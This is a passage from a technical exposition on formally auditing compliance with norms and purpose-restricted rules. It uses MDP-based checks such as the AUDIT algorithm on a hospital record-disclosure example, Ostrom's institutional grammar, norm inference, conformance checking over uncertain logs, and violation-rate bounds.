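The norms still have to connect to the events in the log. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019), in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, give exact definitions for this, using a simulated robot that has to buy batteries in a shop without stealing them. They define an institution as a tuple

$$\mathcal{I} = \langle \textit{Arts}, \textit{Roles}, \textit{Acts}, \textit{Norms} \rangle$$

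where *Arts* are artefacts, such as goods or a cash register. The institution is abstract. The concrete system, which they call a domain, has agents $A$, behaviours $B$, objects $O$ and variables that describe their state. A grounding $\mathcal{G} = \langle \mathcal{G}_A, \mathcal{G}_B, \mathcal{G}_O \rangle$ connects the two:

$$\mathcal{G}_A \subseteq \textit{Roles} \times A, \qquad \mathcal{G}_B \subseteq \textit{Acts} \times B, \qquad \mathcal{G}_O \subseteq \textit{Arts} \times O$$

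In the shop, the grounding links the role of buyer to the robot Robby, the act of getting goods to Robby's "pick" behaviour, and the goods to a pack of batteries. In the hospital, the auditor would ground "physician" in a list of staff accounts, "disclose" in certain software events, and "record" in certain files. These pairs serve as the constitutive norms that define what counts as disclosure. If the auditor grounds "disclose" in emails and file transfers but forgets printing, a physician can carry a paper copy to his practice without violating any norm in the model. If a second hospital has the same rules but different software, the auditor only needs to change the grounding.

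Tomic and colleagues then assign to each norm a set of trajectories (traces over a time interval) that fulfil it and a separate set that violate it. A trajectory in neither set leaves the norm neutral, like the clerk's reporting duty before its deadline. A trajectory $(I,\tau)$ adheres to the institution if it fulfils every norm:

$$(I,\tau) \in [\![\textit{norm}]\!]_F \quad \text{for all } \textit{norm} \in \textit{Norms}$$

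This is stricter than Governatori's definition of compliance, which requires only that a trace violate no norm. The shop's norms oblige a buyer to get the goods, to pay at the cash register, and to get the goods before paying. A visitor who looks around and leaves has done nothing wrong, but if the auditor has grounded him as a buyer, his trajectory does not adhere. The auditor can avoid this by grounding people as buyers only once they have picked something up.

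The definitions can also be too lenient. Tomic and colleagues want Robby to take the batteries and nothing else, but their formula for this norm requires only that it pick up the batteries at least once. A trajectory in which Robby also takes a drill before going to the cash register still adheres to the norm. This may not matter in the simulation, because each extra step slightly reduces the robot's reward and the drill adds none, but a human shopper might want the drill. Adding another norm defined in the paper, which requires every object the buyer picks up to be one of the chosen goods, would close the gap. An auditor can find such gaps by trying to think of an obvious violation that the formal norms allow.

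### Ostrom's framework as a model

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom developed the Institutional Analysis and Development framework, which auditors can use as a checklist when modeling an institution. The framework's basic unit is the action situation, which *Modular Politics* (2020) describes as a game-like set of conditions in which participants make individual choices and collective decisions. Larger institutions consist of linked action situations. For example, a referral is one action situation, and the committee meeting that writes the referral policy is another.

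Ostrom divides the rules of an action situation into seven categories. They are "rules in use", the rules that people actually work by, and these may differ from the written ones. Each category corresponds to a part of a decision model:

| Category | What the rules determine | Part of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Which roles exist | Roles |
| Boundary | Who enters or leaves a role | Grounding of roles |
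| Choice | What people in a role may, must or must not do | Actions and norms |
| Aggregation | Whose agreement a decision needs | Effects of joint actions |
| Information | Who can know what | Observations |
| Payoff | Who bears which costs and gets which benefits | Rewards and sanctions |
| Scope | Which outcomes are allowed | Target states of norms |

An auditor needs more than a rulebook to fill in this table. *'Team-in-the-loop'* (2023), which proposes the framework for studying the effects of AI on teams, says that a full analysis requires input from many stakeholders.

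Sue Crawford and Ostrom devised a "grammar of institutions" that splits a single rule into five components: attributes (whom the rule applies to), a deontic (must, must not or may), an aim (the action or outcome), conditions, and an "or else". The hospital's narrower rule becomes "physicians / must not / send a record to an outside party / when the X-ray suffices / or else they pay a penalty and lose the case". Four of these components match the tuple $\langle \delta, X, E, \kappa \rangle$ from the normative MDP. The deontic is $\delta$, the conditions are the context $X$, the aim gives the target states $E$, and the "or else" is the sanction $\kappa$. The tuple leaves out attributes because it describes only one agent. The grammar doesn't include the probability of detection, and written rules rarely state it, so the auditor has to estimate it from records of past enforcement.

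Modellers have used this grammar in simulations of shared resources such as fisheries. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) describes a cycle in which each simulated agent checks its rules before acting (for example, "must not harvest more than 5 units"), harvests, and then updates its rules based on the result. Groups of these agents can develop quotas or rotation schemes that nobody imposed on them. An auditor can read an agent's rules directly, although they may have changed since the act in question.

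*Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) compresses Ostrom's work into a single score for an action $\alpha$:

$$\Pi(\alpha) = \sum_{m=1}^{8} \omega_m\, f\big(\text{Compliance}(\alpha, \text{Rule}_m)\big) - \sum_{m=1}^{8} \rho_m \Pr(\text{Sanction} \mid \text{Rule}_m)$$

Here $\omega_m$ is the weight of a rule and $\rho_m$ is the severity of its sanction. The formula has two flaws. First, the eight "rules" are Ostrom's design principles for institutions, such as having monitors or a way to resolve conflicts, and it makes little sense to ask whether one fisherman's catch complies with a principle like these. Second, the probability of a sanction depends on the rule but not on the action, so the second sum is the same for every action and can't affect which one scores best. An auditor would need the probability of a sanction given both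 the rule and the action.

### Roles and norms in a reinsurance company

Reinsurers insure insurance companies against very large losses, such as those from hurricanes. *Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Decision-Making in Simulator-Coupled Environments* (Dong, 2025) models a reinsurer in which AI agents based on language models do the analysis and people make the final decisions. Each agent has a role, and a table lists the roles that each workflow requires. Pricing a contract requires seven roles, including contract interpretation, hazard modelling, price setting, governance and checks on the company's capital.

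In Dong's example, the company is considering a contract covering wind damage on a coast. The pricing agent proposes terms. If those terms would leave the company with too little capital, the capital agent replies with a constraint. If the company already has too many risks on that coast, the portfolio agent may object. The pricing agent revises its proposal until no objection remains. The governance agent then checks the result and calls in people if it finds an unresolved problem.

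At the end, an audit-trail agent logs the whole exchange. But the table lists seven roles that pricing requires, and neither this role nor the one that calls in people is among them. Real organisations have similar gaps between their charts and their practice, so an auditor should compare the official list of roles with an actual case.

The formal model is a tuple

$$\langle S, \{\mathcal{A}_i\}, T, \{\Omega_i\}, O, C, R, \mathcal{N}, \mathcal{U} \rangle$$

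The model has states $S$, actions $\mathcal{A}_i$ and observations $\Omega_i$ for each agent $i$, a transition function $T$, a function $O$ that gives the probabilities of observations, a network $C$ of who may send messages to whom, and several rewards $R$. It also includes the obligations, permissions and prohibitions in $\mathcal{N}$ and the external regulations on solvency and accounting in $\mathcal{U}$. Together, these determine a set of feasible decisions, and the agents look within it for the best combination of price, capital use and portfolio risk.

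This is regimentation, because a contract that breaks a solvency rule is not among the options. A real reinsurer can sign such a contract, so an auditor would have to put the forbidden decisions back into the model. The message log helps, since it includes proposals that the capital agent rejected and shows how often the pricing agent tested the limits.

Dong also calculates transitions with external simulators, including catastrophe models, instead of a fixed table of probabilities. If a hurricane model underestimates losses, a contract that the company can't afford can therefore be wrongly counted as feasible and permitted.

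Dong, who works for a reinsurance analytics firm, reports that the agents set more consistent prices and interpreted clauses more accurately than fixed automation or a single language model. The tests used a synthetic environment, so they provide no evidence that the model matches how any real reinsurer works.

### Translating written rules

Someone has to turn the written rules into formal ones, which is slow. Alcaraz notes that people often have to write structured norms by hand, and that the reasons for exceptions may be even harder to find than the norms. His thesis therefore includes an algorithm that extracts these reasons automatically.

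Ostrom's grammar specifies the parts of a rule that a program can look for in a text. *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* (2025) uses it to extract roles, actions and deontics from the written governance rules of software projects. An auditor would also need conditions and sanctions. Conditions are probably harder to extract, because a rule's exceptions may be in a different paragraph or document.

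Even a low error rate would probably leave mistakes in a long set of rules. The section of the Australian telecommunications code that Governatori and his partner translated by hand came to 176 rules. If a program translated each rule correctly with a probability of 98 per cent, and its errors were independent, it would have about a 3 per cent chance of getting all 176 right, and on average it would get three or four wrong.

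The kind of error matters as well as the number. A lost exception leads to false accusations, which the accused will contest, so the auditor will probably hear about the mistake. If the program loses a prohibition, the model finds no violation of it and nobody complains. Checking only flagged cases won't reveal the missing prohibition, so the auditor should also compare a random sample of the original clauses with their translations.

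Rules also change. *An institutional approach to computational social creativity* (2016) points out that Ostrom's rules are, at their simplest, if-then statements that each contain a logical test, so changing a rule means writing a new test. An auditor should keep the old tests and the dates they applied, because conduct has to be judged by the rules in force at the time.

### Norms that nobody wrote down

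Some norms exist only in practice, and an auditor may have to infer them from what people do. Oldenburg and Tan (2024) do this in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*. They simulate a Markov game, which is an MDP with more than one agent. The agents gather apples, which regrow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. One possible norm is that agents in the cleaner role must clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30 per cent polluted.

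A newcomer doesn't know the norms but assumes that the others share them and mostly comply while otherwise pursuing their own interests. When an agent leaves the apples to clean the river, which earns it nothing directly, the newcomer becomes more confident that there is an obligation to clean. It updates the probability of each possible set of norms $N$ by Bayes' rule:

$$P(N \mid \text{action}) \propto P(\text{action} \mid N)\, P(N)$$

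Suppose an auditor suspects an unwritten norm that nurses must log off a shared computer after each use, and gives it a prior probability of 10 per cent. Logging in again takes a minute, so without the norm a nurse would log off only 20 per cent of the time. With the norm, she would log off 95 per cent of the time. After one nurse logs off, the probability of the norm rises to 35 per cent, and after three nurses log off independently, it reaches 92 per cent. If a fourth leaves the computer logged in, the probability drops to 43 per cent.

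Now suppose the software logs nurses off automatically. The same regularity appears in the log, but it is not evidence of a norm because it would appear without one. People may always do something because it is the easiest or most useful option, so their conduct is evidence of a norm only to the extent that they would otherwise have acted differently. The auditor therefore needs an accurate model of their interests. An auditor who overlooks a benefit of logging off, such as keeping colleagues from changing one's notes, will mistake self-interest for obedience to a norm.

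Inverse constrained reinforcement learning has the same weakness. It takes the reward function as given and looks for the constraints that best explain why people passed up actions with higher rewards. If the reward function is wrong, the method can infer a constraint that nobody followed.

Scheutz and Little use a simpler method in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*. Their program observes others shopping in a simulated supermarket. If it has seen only one action in a given state, it treats that action as obligatory. If it has seen several, it treats them all as permitted. It treats any action it has not seen in that state as forbidden. By comparing different routes through the shop, it can also infer more general duties, such as getting a basket and later paying for the goods. The program committed no violations in its shopping task. But Scheutz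 and Little warn that an action treated as obligatory may only be the best one in that state, and one treated as forbidden may only be inefficient.

This caution suits a robot that has to stay out of trouble, but it would be unfair in an audit, because the first physician to try a better treatment would be judged in violation just for doing something new. The method also assumes the people it observes follow the norms. If every physician in a department sends records to his own practice, the program will classify this as permitted or even obligatory. Oldenburg and Tan allow for occasional violations, but a violation that everyone commits would mislead their agents too.

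Sanctions help an auditor distinguish norms from habits. If a ward manager reprimands a nurse for staying logged in, at least the manager regards it as a breach. A single reprimand may reflect only that manager's opinion, so the auditor should check whether others react the same way and whether the nurses say there is a rule. Learning from sanctions alone is slow. Oldenburg and Tan report that their agents needed orders of magnitude less experience than programs that learned norms from sanctions by trial and error.

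### Testing the model

Before using the model on the disputed case, the auditor should test it on past cases whose verdicts are known and that were not used to build it. If a past log contains a step that is impossible under the model, either the model or the log is wrong. If a referral is noncompliant under the model but the hospital's own experts consider it exemplary, the model may be missing a state or an exception.

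Past verdicts are a biased sample because they come from reported cases, which tend to be flagrant. The auditor can supplement them by generating traces from the model and asking staff whether each one could happen and whether it would be allowed. The auditor can also ask staff about the last time a rule got in their way, which often reveals an unwritten exception.

An auditor should have a reason for each correction to the model other than the verdict it produces. An auditor who is convinced that the physician is guilty can nearly always find a discount factor or a reward that leads to a guilty verdict. One safeguard is to settle the model in writing before opening the log of the disputed case.

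An auditor can use records to correct some errors in the model. Tschantz and colleagues suggest refining it in a way similar to Experience-Based Access Management, which repeatedly refines a hospital's hierarchy of staff roles to make its access controls more accurate. But if the refinements simply follow what staff open, they will gradually add widespread snooping to the model as legitimate work.

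## Checking recorded behaviour against the model

Once the auditor has a model, a program can compare it with the log. Tschantz and colleagues wrote one, called AUDIT, for rules about purpose. AUDIT takes an MDP, whose reward function measures a purpose $p$, and a behaviour $b = [s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_n, a_n]$, which lists the auditee's states and the action they took in each. It determines whether someone planning only for $p$ could have produced $b$.

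### The AUDIT algorithm

AUDIT makes five checks and stops at the first failure:

1. Every $s_i$ is a state of the model and every $a_i$ is one of its actions.
2. Each state can follow from the previous one, so $t(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i) > 0$.
3. If a state occurs more than once, the auditee takes the same action in it each time.
4. Each action is optimal, so $Q^*(s_i,a_i) = V^*(s_i)$.
5. Each action except Stop is non-redundant, so $Q^*(s_i,a_i) > 0$.

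The first three checks test whether the behaviour is possible in the model. AUDIT then solves the MDP to find $V^*$, which takes most of the running time, and makes the last two checks at each step. It returns "true" if any check fails and "false" if all pass. Since "true" can mean guilt or innocence, depending on the rule, "mismatch" and "match" are clearer names.

AUDIT can answer the question one step at a time, even though the question is about a whole strategy. Tschantz and colleagues prove this by taking any non-redundant optimal strategy and replacing its actions with the logged ones in the states that the auditee visited. If every logged action passes the last two checks, the new strategy is also optimal and non-redundant, and it could have produced the log. AUDIT needs the third check because the replacement only works if the log never pairs one state with two different actions.

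The third check can cause false accusations. Suppose an MRI scan from s4 is as good as sending the record, and the model continues from one patient to the next. A physician who sends one patient's record and orders a scan for another will fail the check, even though both choices were the best available. The auditor can avoid this by auditing each patient separately or by dropping the check. The other checks still catch any action that is worse than an available alternative.

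### Two hospital logs

Tschantz and colleagues apply the method to two logs from the hospital. In the first, the X-ray was clear and the physician sent the record to his practice before making the diagnosis. In the second, the X-ray did not suffice, so he sent the record, the test succeeded and he made the diagnosis. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values are as follows:

| Log | State and action | Value of the action | Best value in that state | Result |
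|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | s1, take the X-ray | 10.50 | 10.50 | Pass |
| First | s2, send | 10.80 | 12.00 | Not optimal |
| Second | s1, take the X-ray | 10.50 | 10.50 | Pass |
| Second | s4, send | 8.64 | 8.64 | Pass |
| Second | s5, diagnose | 12.00 | 12.00 | Pass |
| Second | s6, Stop | 0 | 0 | Pass |

AUDIT stops at the second step of the first log and reports a mismatch, so the physician broke the rule that he may send records only for treatment. The second log matches, and its audit is inconclusive.

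AUDIT would report a mismatch at s2 even if the gap were only 0.001. An auditor who wants to treat close alternatives as ties can count an action as a mismatch only if its value falls short of $V^*$ by more than a chosen tolerance.

The auditor should also check which step caused the mismatch. Suppose the physician sends the record from s4, the test succeeds, and he then stops without making a diagnosis. AUDIT reports a mismatch at s5, where stopping is worth 0 and diagnosing is worth 12. Stopping doesn't violate the rule, which covers only disclosures, but it is a reason to doubt that he sent the record for treatment. He may also have forgotten the patient.

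### What each result proves

A mismatch means that the auditee was not planning for $p$ alone, provided that the model is right and the auditee plans as well as the model assumes. What this proves depends on the rule:

| Result for purpose $p$ | Exclusivity rule: only for $p$ | Prohibitive rule: not for $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | Violation | Compliance |
| Match | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

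(The top right entry also assumes that the auditee had a single purpose. As the previous discussion of mixed motives showed, a physician who wants both the fee and the diagnosis can produce a mismatch for profit.)

A match never proves compliance with an exclusivity rule, because someone with a different purpose could have taken the same actions. The second log also fits a physician who wants the fee and finishes the case to keep his job.

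The log also covers only the states that occurred. The physician in the second log never faced a clear X-ray, so he might send every record to his practice.

If the hospital has both kinds of rule, the auditor can run AUDIT once for treatment and once for profit. Tschantz and colleagues recommend investigating a possible breach of the rule against profit only if the log matches profit but not treatment. The first log meets this condition if the profit model includes a small reward for finishing the case. The second log does not meet it. The physician has tenable deniability, so an investigation would probably waste the auditor's time. Not investigating is reasonable for a single referral, but a physician who makes many such referrals may deserve a closer look.

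### Approximate values

Large MDPs are hard to solve exactly, so Tschantz and colleagues used value iteration. This method starts with a guess at the value of each state and improves it in rounds until no value changes by more than a threshold $\epsilon$. The remaining error is at most

$$B = \frac{2\epsilon\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

Rounding errors in an approximate program could lead to a false accusation. To prevent this, the researchers' version reports an action as suboptimal only if its highest possible value is below the lowest possible value of the best action.

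With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the error is at most 0.18. If the estimates are correct, sending the record from s2 is worth at most $0.9 \times 12.18 \approx 10.96$ and the best action is worth at least 11.82, so the program still finds the violation. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the error could be 1.8, the bounds become 12.42 and 10.2, and the program misses the violation. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon$ would have to be below about 0.0003 to find the violation, because the gap between the two actions' values is smaller and the error bound is larger.

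A mismatch from the approximate program is therefore as reliable as one from the exact program, but a match may occur only because the approximation was too coarse. The auditor can repeat the run with a smaller $\epsilon$.

Tschantz and colleagues point out that the approximate program misses one kind of violation whatever the value of $\epsilon$. Sending the record from s6, after the diagnosis, is worth exactly 0, so AUDIT should report it as redundant. But the highest value the approximation allows is always slightly above 0, however small the error, so the approximate program never reports it. This is a serious problem for a hospital concerned about staff looking at records after treatment has ended. Giving each access a small negative reward fixes this. With a reward of −0.1, sending is worse than stopping at s6, and the program finds the violation with $\epsilon = 0.001$.

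### Model error or misconduct

AUDIT also reports a mismatch when the behaviour is impossible in the model. Suppose a physician gets an unclear X-ray, takes a second one that is clear, and makes the diagnosis without sending the record anywhere. In the hospital model, a second X-ray has no effect, so the step from s4 to s2 has probability zero. Under the exclusivity rule, AUDIT's result counts as a violation, although the physician found a way to treat the patient without disclosing anything.

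Under a prohibitive rule, the same error would lead the auditor to clear the auditee. An impossible log matches no purpose, including profit, so the auditor would conclude that the physician had obeyed the rule against profit.

The simplest remedy is to change the program so that it reports which check failed and at which step. If one of the first three checks fails, the auditor should examine the model and the log before the person.

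The past cases set aside for testing the model show how common such errors are. If 6 out of 200 contain an impossible step, the model or the records are wrong in about 3 per cent of cases, so an impossible step in the disputed log is weak evidence for any conclusion.

This test doesn't reveal every modelling error. If second opinions are more useful than the model assumes, a referral from s2 is possible in the model but wrongly counts as suboptimal. To find such errors, the auditor can run AUDIT on staff who have no motive to break the rule, such as physicians who earn nothing from the practice. If 12 per cent of their cases with clear X-rays produce a mismatch, compared with 14 per cent of the suspect's, the model is probably too strict. If the figures are 1 per cent and 40 per cent, a modelling error is a less likely explanation for the suspect's mismatches.

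The auditor can vary the parameters to see how wrong the model would have to be for the verdict to change. At s2, with a discount factor of 0.9, a diagnosis after an outside test would need a value of $12/0.9 \approx 13.3$ to justify the delay, 11 per cent more than an immediate diagnosis. The auditor can then ask radiologists whether an improvement of that size is plausible, which is easier to judge than the exact improvement.

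### Incomplete logs

AUDIT assumes that the log records every state and action. If it doesn't, the auditor has to consider every behaviour that could have produced the log. Let $C(\ell)$ be the set of these candidates for a log $\ell$, and let $N_p$ be the set of behaviours that someone planning only for $p$ could produce. The auditor has a mismatch only if the two sets have nothing in common:

$$C(\ell) \cap N_p = \emptyset$$

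Suppose the hospital's log records the actions "take the X-ray, send, diagnose" but not what the X-ray showed. The audit is inconclusive because one candidate path, through s2 and s3, is a violation, while the other, through s4 and s5, is a match.

A missing entry can add candidates but never remove any, so gaps in the log can turn a finding of violation into an inconclusive result. An auditee with something to hide therefore benefits from poor records. An institution that relies on audits needs a separate rule, with its own sanction, that requires staff to keep the log.

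The number of candidates can grow quickly. *Conformance Checking over Uncertain Event Data* (Pegoraro, Uysal and van der Aalst, 2020) lists three causes of uncertainty in logs: errors, coarse recording and ambiguous data such as free text. For example, if a system records dates but not times, the order of two events on the same day is lost. In the hospital, that order could determine the result of the check, because the physician's practice cannot use a record that it receives before the X-ray.

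One of their example cases has only five events. One event could be any of three activities and another could be either of two. A third may not have happened, and if it did, it came before, between or after two of the others. A fourth may not have happened either. Even if all the events belong to the same case, there are up to $3 \times 2 \times 4 \times 2 = 48$ possible versions of what happened.

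If the log is missing only actions and no state recurs, the auditor can check at each step whether at least one possible action is optimal and non-redundant, without listing every combination of possible actions. Missing states are harder to handle because each possible state changes which states could come before and after it.

Pegoraro and colleagues also distinguish strong uncertainty, where the auditor knows only which values are possible, from weak uncertainty, where the auditor also knows their probabilities. With probabilities, the auditor can learn something even from an inconclusive log. A physician who follows the best strategy for treatment produces the sequence "take, send, diagnose" for 8 per cent of patients, while one who always sends the record produces it for 98 per cent, so the log is about 12 times as likely under the second strategy. This doesn't prove a violation, but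 it is a good reason to look for the X-ray.

Some facts are missing from a log because they lie in the future or depend on someone's judgement. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, treat each fact as true, false or unknown. Their program checks as much of a rule as the log allows and returns the rest as a shorter rule to check when more information arrives. They prove that any later version of the log satisfies the shorter rule exactly when it satisfies the original.

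One of their rules allows a hospital to send health information if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient has consented. Suppose the log shows that the recipient is the patient's doctor and the message is labelled "specialist review", but a clinic's consent forms have not arrived. It is then unclear whether a specialist review is treatment and whether the patient consented. If the forms arrive and show that the patient had not consented, a person still has to decide whether a specialist review is treatment.

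Garg and colleagues estimate how much of the checking this would automate for the 84 HIPAA clauses about sending information. The program could settle every condition in 17 clauses and at least 80 per cent of the conditions in another 24. The other 43 would need more human judgement. An MDP can help with some of those judgements, such as whether an act served treatment, but it can't establish whether a hospital official believed that a death was suspicious.

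### Monitors, justifications and alignments

For norms that don't depend on purpose, the auditor often doesn't need rewards and probabilities. *Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms* describes a monitoring program that tracks each norm through five states: abstract, activated, violated, not violated and expired. When an observer reports an event, the program moves the norm to its new state and records the event as the reason.

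In one example, a traffic warden who finds an illegally parked car must post a penalty notice or call a tow truck before leaving. Leaving without doing either violates the obligation but also makes it expire. The monitor therefore has to check for violations before checking whether the norm has expired. Otherwise it would move the norm directly from "not violated" to "expired" and record that she had complied.

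The monitor's findings depend on who reports the events. Suppose a buyer has to pay a supplier within seven days. If the monitor relies on the supplier to confirm the payment, the supplier can deny receiving it and have the buyer punished. If the monitor accepts a message from the buyer as proof, the buyer can send the message without paying. The framework therefore requires both parties to agree in advance on what counts as payment and on an observer they trust, such as a bank.

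AUDIT has the same weakness. If the physician himself records whether the X-ray was clear, he can enter a clear one as unclear. This moves the case from s2 to s4, so AUDIT counts a violation as a match. The hospital could have a second radiologist reread a sample of the X-rays without seeing the physician's notes.

Another approach is to make the person who acts collect the evidence. Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen (2025), in *JustAct*, present a framework for organisations that share sensitive data under many different policies. Each action carries a bundle of messages that justifies it, and the action is permitted if it meets three conditions:

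- It is valid, which means that the policies in the bundle do not conflict with the action or each other.
- It is sourced, which means that the author of each message has actually stated it.
- It is based on an agreement that is in force, which the bundle must include.

The physician would have to attach the hospital's agreement on outside consultations and a radiologist's statement that the X-ray was unclear. An auditor could check these attachments without knowing every other policy in the system. This also protects privacy, since a policy can reveal sensitive information, such as that a named patient has cancer.

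Esterhuyse and colleagues prove that new statements can't make a permitted action impermissible in retrospect. Agreements can change, but whether an action is permitted depends on the agreements in force at the time. If an author still hasn't stated a message the action relies on by the time of the audit, the action was never permitted. Even if all the messages have been stated by then, the action may not have been permitted, because an author might have stated one only after the action. Esterhuyse and colleagues' software prevents this by accepting an action only if its messages already exist.

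An inconclusive result with AUDIT leaves the physician unpunished, whereas under JustAct he is in violation if he can't justify the referral, even if it was the best treatment. But the bundle proves only that the radiologist made the statement, not that it was true, and a physician with a complete justification can still act for the fee.

Conformance checking, which comes from research on business processes, measures how far a log departs from a process model. The usual method finds the path through the model closest to the log and counts the differences, such as extra or missing steps. The pairing of the log with that path is called an alignment. If the model allows sending only after an unclear X-ray, the first hospital log has one extra step and the second has none.

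For an uncertain log, Pegoraro and colleagues calculate the best and worst possible scores. If the X-ray's result is missing, the best score is zero extra steps and the worst is one. *Conformance Checking with Uncertainty via SMT (Extended Version)* (2022) instead looks for the single version of the log with the lowest total penalty. The total can include a penalty for choosing an unlikely version, so that such a version isn't selected merely because it fits the model perfectly.

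Such a score is useful for ranking thousands of logs, but it doesn't measure how serious a departure is. A simple count gives an extra disclosure the same weight as a missing form. Somebody also has to draw the process model. For purpose rules, an auditor can derive it from the MDP by listing the behaviours that a person planning for the purpose could produce.

### From single logs to rates

An auditor often wants to know how frequently someone breaks a rule, and a run of clean logs gives only a limited answer. If each case independently has a probability $p$ of containing a violation, the chance of finding none in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

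$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 clean cases, the violation rate could therefore still be as high as about 3 per cent. The auditor needs about 3,000 clean cases to lower the bound to 0.1 per cent. One violation in 100 cases raises the bound from 3 to about 4.7 per cent.

The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every violation. If incomplete logs or coarse approximations hide half of them, the bound doubles to $6/n$. The formula also requires cases in which a violation could reasonably occur. Suppose the hospital forbids all outside disclosure and the auditor wants to know how often the physician breaks this rule when the X-ray is unclear. Only about 10 of 100 patients are relevant, and if he sent none of their records, the upper bound is still 26 per cent.

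Probabilistic model checking calculates the violation rate from a model and a known strategy instead of estimating it from a sample. Once the strategy is fixed, the software solves a set of equations for the probability of a violation, as in the example of the aircraft engine contracts. Under the strategy that is best for treatment, the probability of violating the ban on outside disclosure is exactly 10 per cent per patient. The probability of a rare violation is no harder to calculate than that of a common one, whereas a sample would need about three million cases without a violation to show that the rate is below one in a million.

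The calculated figure is only as accurate as the model. If the model uses 10 per cent for unclear X-rays but 15 per cent are unclear, the true rate is 15 per cent, and more computing will not reveal the error. Using a sample doesn't require transition probabilities, but it provides little information about situations that the sample doesn't contain.

The auditor also has to know the strategy. Without it, the software can calculate only the lowest and highest rates that any strategy could produce. For the ban on disclosure, these are 0 and 100 per cent, because the physician could send no records or all of them.

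When the strategy is unknown, the auditor can calculate how often a compliant strategy would lead to the recorded action and compare that rate with the log. Suppose the hospital allows referrals only for treatment, and the X-ray findings are missing for all of a physician's last 20 patients. He sent eight of their records to his practice. Each of the eight logs is inconclusive alone, but a physician following the best strategy for treatment would send one record in ten, and would have about a 0.04 per cent chance of sending eight or more out of 20. Before accusing him, the auditor should find out whether his cases are unusually difficult, because if 40 per cent of his patients have unclear X-rays, the best treatment would require eight referrals.

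## What the norms require and what the incentives reward

A physician who sends too many records to his own practice may want the fee, but the log doesn't record his motive. Whether the reward function in the auditor's model measures that motive depends on what the auditor takes the numbers to mean.

### Three readings of a reward

The number $r(s,a)$ can stand for any of these:

- **Purpose score:** how well the act serves an allowed purpose. In the hospital model, a diagnosis scores 12 for treatment.
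- **Wants:** how much the auditee values the result, whether for the patient's sake, for money or for an early evening.
- **Pay:** what the institution or the market gives him for the act, such as a fee of 9 for a referral, minus any penalties.

AUDIT uses rewards that measure how far the agent has achieved a purpose. Tschantz and colleagues contrast their model with one by Mao and Gratch, in which rewards measure how much the agent wants a goal. Normative MDPs usually combine incentives with the agent's desires, because they deduct sanctions from the reward of a self-interested agent.

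If an auditor uses pay to score how well an action serves the purpose, the standard for compliance changes with the pay. Suppose referrals pay 9 and the auditor fits the reward function to the accounts. Sending the record then becomes the best action in the model even when the X-ray is clear, so a needless referral appears compliant. Raising what the practice pays for needless referrals makes them look more proper.

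An auditor who treated the purpose score as a description of what people want would make a different error. The auditor would predict that nobody sends a record from s2, where the X-ray is clear, and so would not assign anyone to check those cases.

Pay is also a poor measure of what the physician wants. At s2, sending the record earns him the fee of 9 but lowers the treatment value from 12 to 10.8, because the discount factor is 0.9. If he values a point of treatment at $w$ points of money, he sends the record only if $9 > 1.2w$. If $w$ is above 7.5, he makes the diagnosis immediately and forgoes the fee. The accounts look the same whatever $w$ is, so a fee shows only that he had an opportunity.

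### The deniability case, corrected

Tschantz and colleagues illustrate tenable deniability with their profit model, which assigns a reward of 9 to sending a record from s2 or s4 and none to a diagnosis. They claim that the best strategy for treatment is also optimal for profit, but it is not, as the discussion of mixed motives showed.

Over a whole case, the treatment strategy earns an expected profit of 0.81, while the most profitable strategy earns 8.1. The same rewards and claim appear in their 2011 report and in the full version of the 2012 paper.

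Even the physician's recorded actions are inconsistent with acting for profit. If the auditor runs AUDIT for profit on the log in which the physician sends the record from s4 and then makes the diagnosis, the algorithm reports a mismatch at the unpaid diagnosis, which would clear the physician of acting for profit.

The idea of deniability survives with different rewards:

| What the profit model pays for | Best action for profit at s2 | Does the log through s4 fit profit? | Same strategy as for treatment? |
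|---|---|---|---|
| 9 for sending from s2 or s4 | Send | No | No |
| 9 for sending from s2 or s4, and 1 for each diagnosis | Send | Yes | No |
| 9 for sending from s4 only, and 1 for each diagnosis | Diagnose | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, diagnosing immediately at s2 is worth 1 and sending first is worth 0.9. From s4, sending is worth $9 + 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 1 = 9.72$. The two strategies then agree in every state for any discount factor between 0 and 1.

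In the middle row, the physician's log from s4 is consistent with both purposes, but this protects him only temporarily. Nine in ten patients have a clear X-ray, and the two strategies differ for those patients. After two patients, there is a 99 per cent chance that he has seen at least one with a clear X-ray. In the last row, no number of complete logs can distinguish the two purposes.

The last row also shows how sensible payment rules would look. If the patient's insurer enforces its rule that a referral needs a medical reason, a referral from s2 earns nothing. Deniability is therefore greatest where pay most closely matches the purpose. As long as the payment rules hold, a greedy physician treats patients exactly as a devoted one would, so this deniability does not harm them.

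### Why behaviour does not reveal a motive

The overlap between treatment and profit reflects a general result about MDPs: many reward functions produce the same optimal strategies, so a strategy can't identify the reward function behind it. For example, multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes no decision. A reward of zero everywhere makes every strategy optimal, but the non-redundancy condition excludes this explanation because someone who wanted nothing would stop.

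A less obvious transformation moves reward from one step to another. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state and define

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} t(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent receives a bonus for arriving in a state and gives it back on leaving. The new value of each action is $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. All the actions available in a state lose the same amount, so their ranking and the gaps between them don't change.

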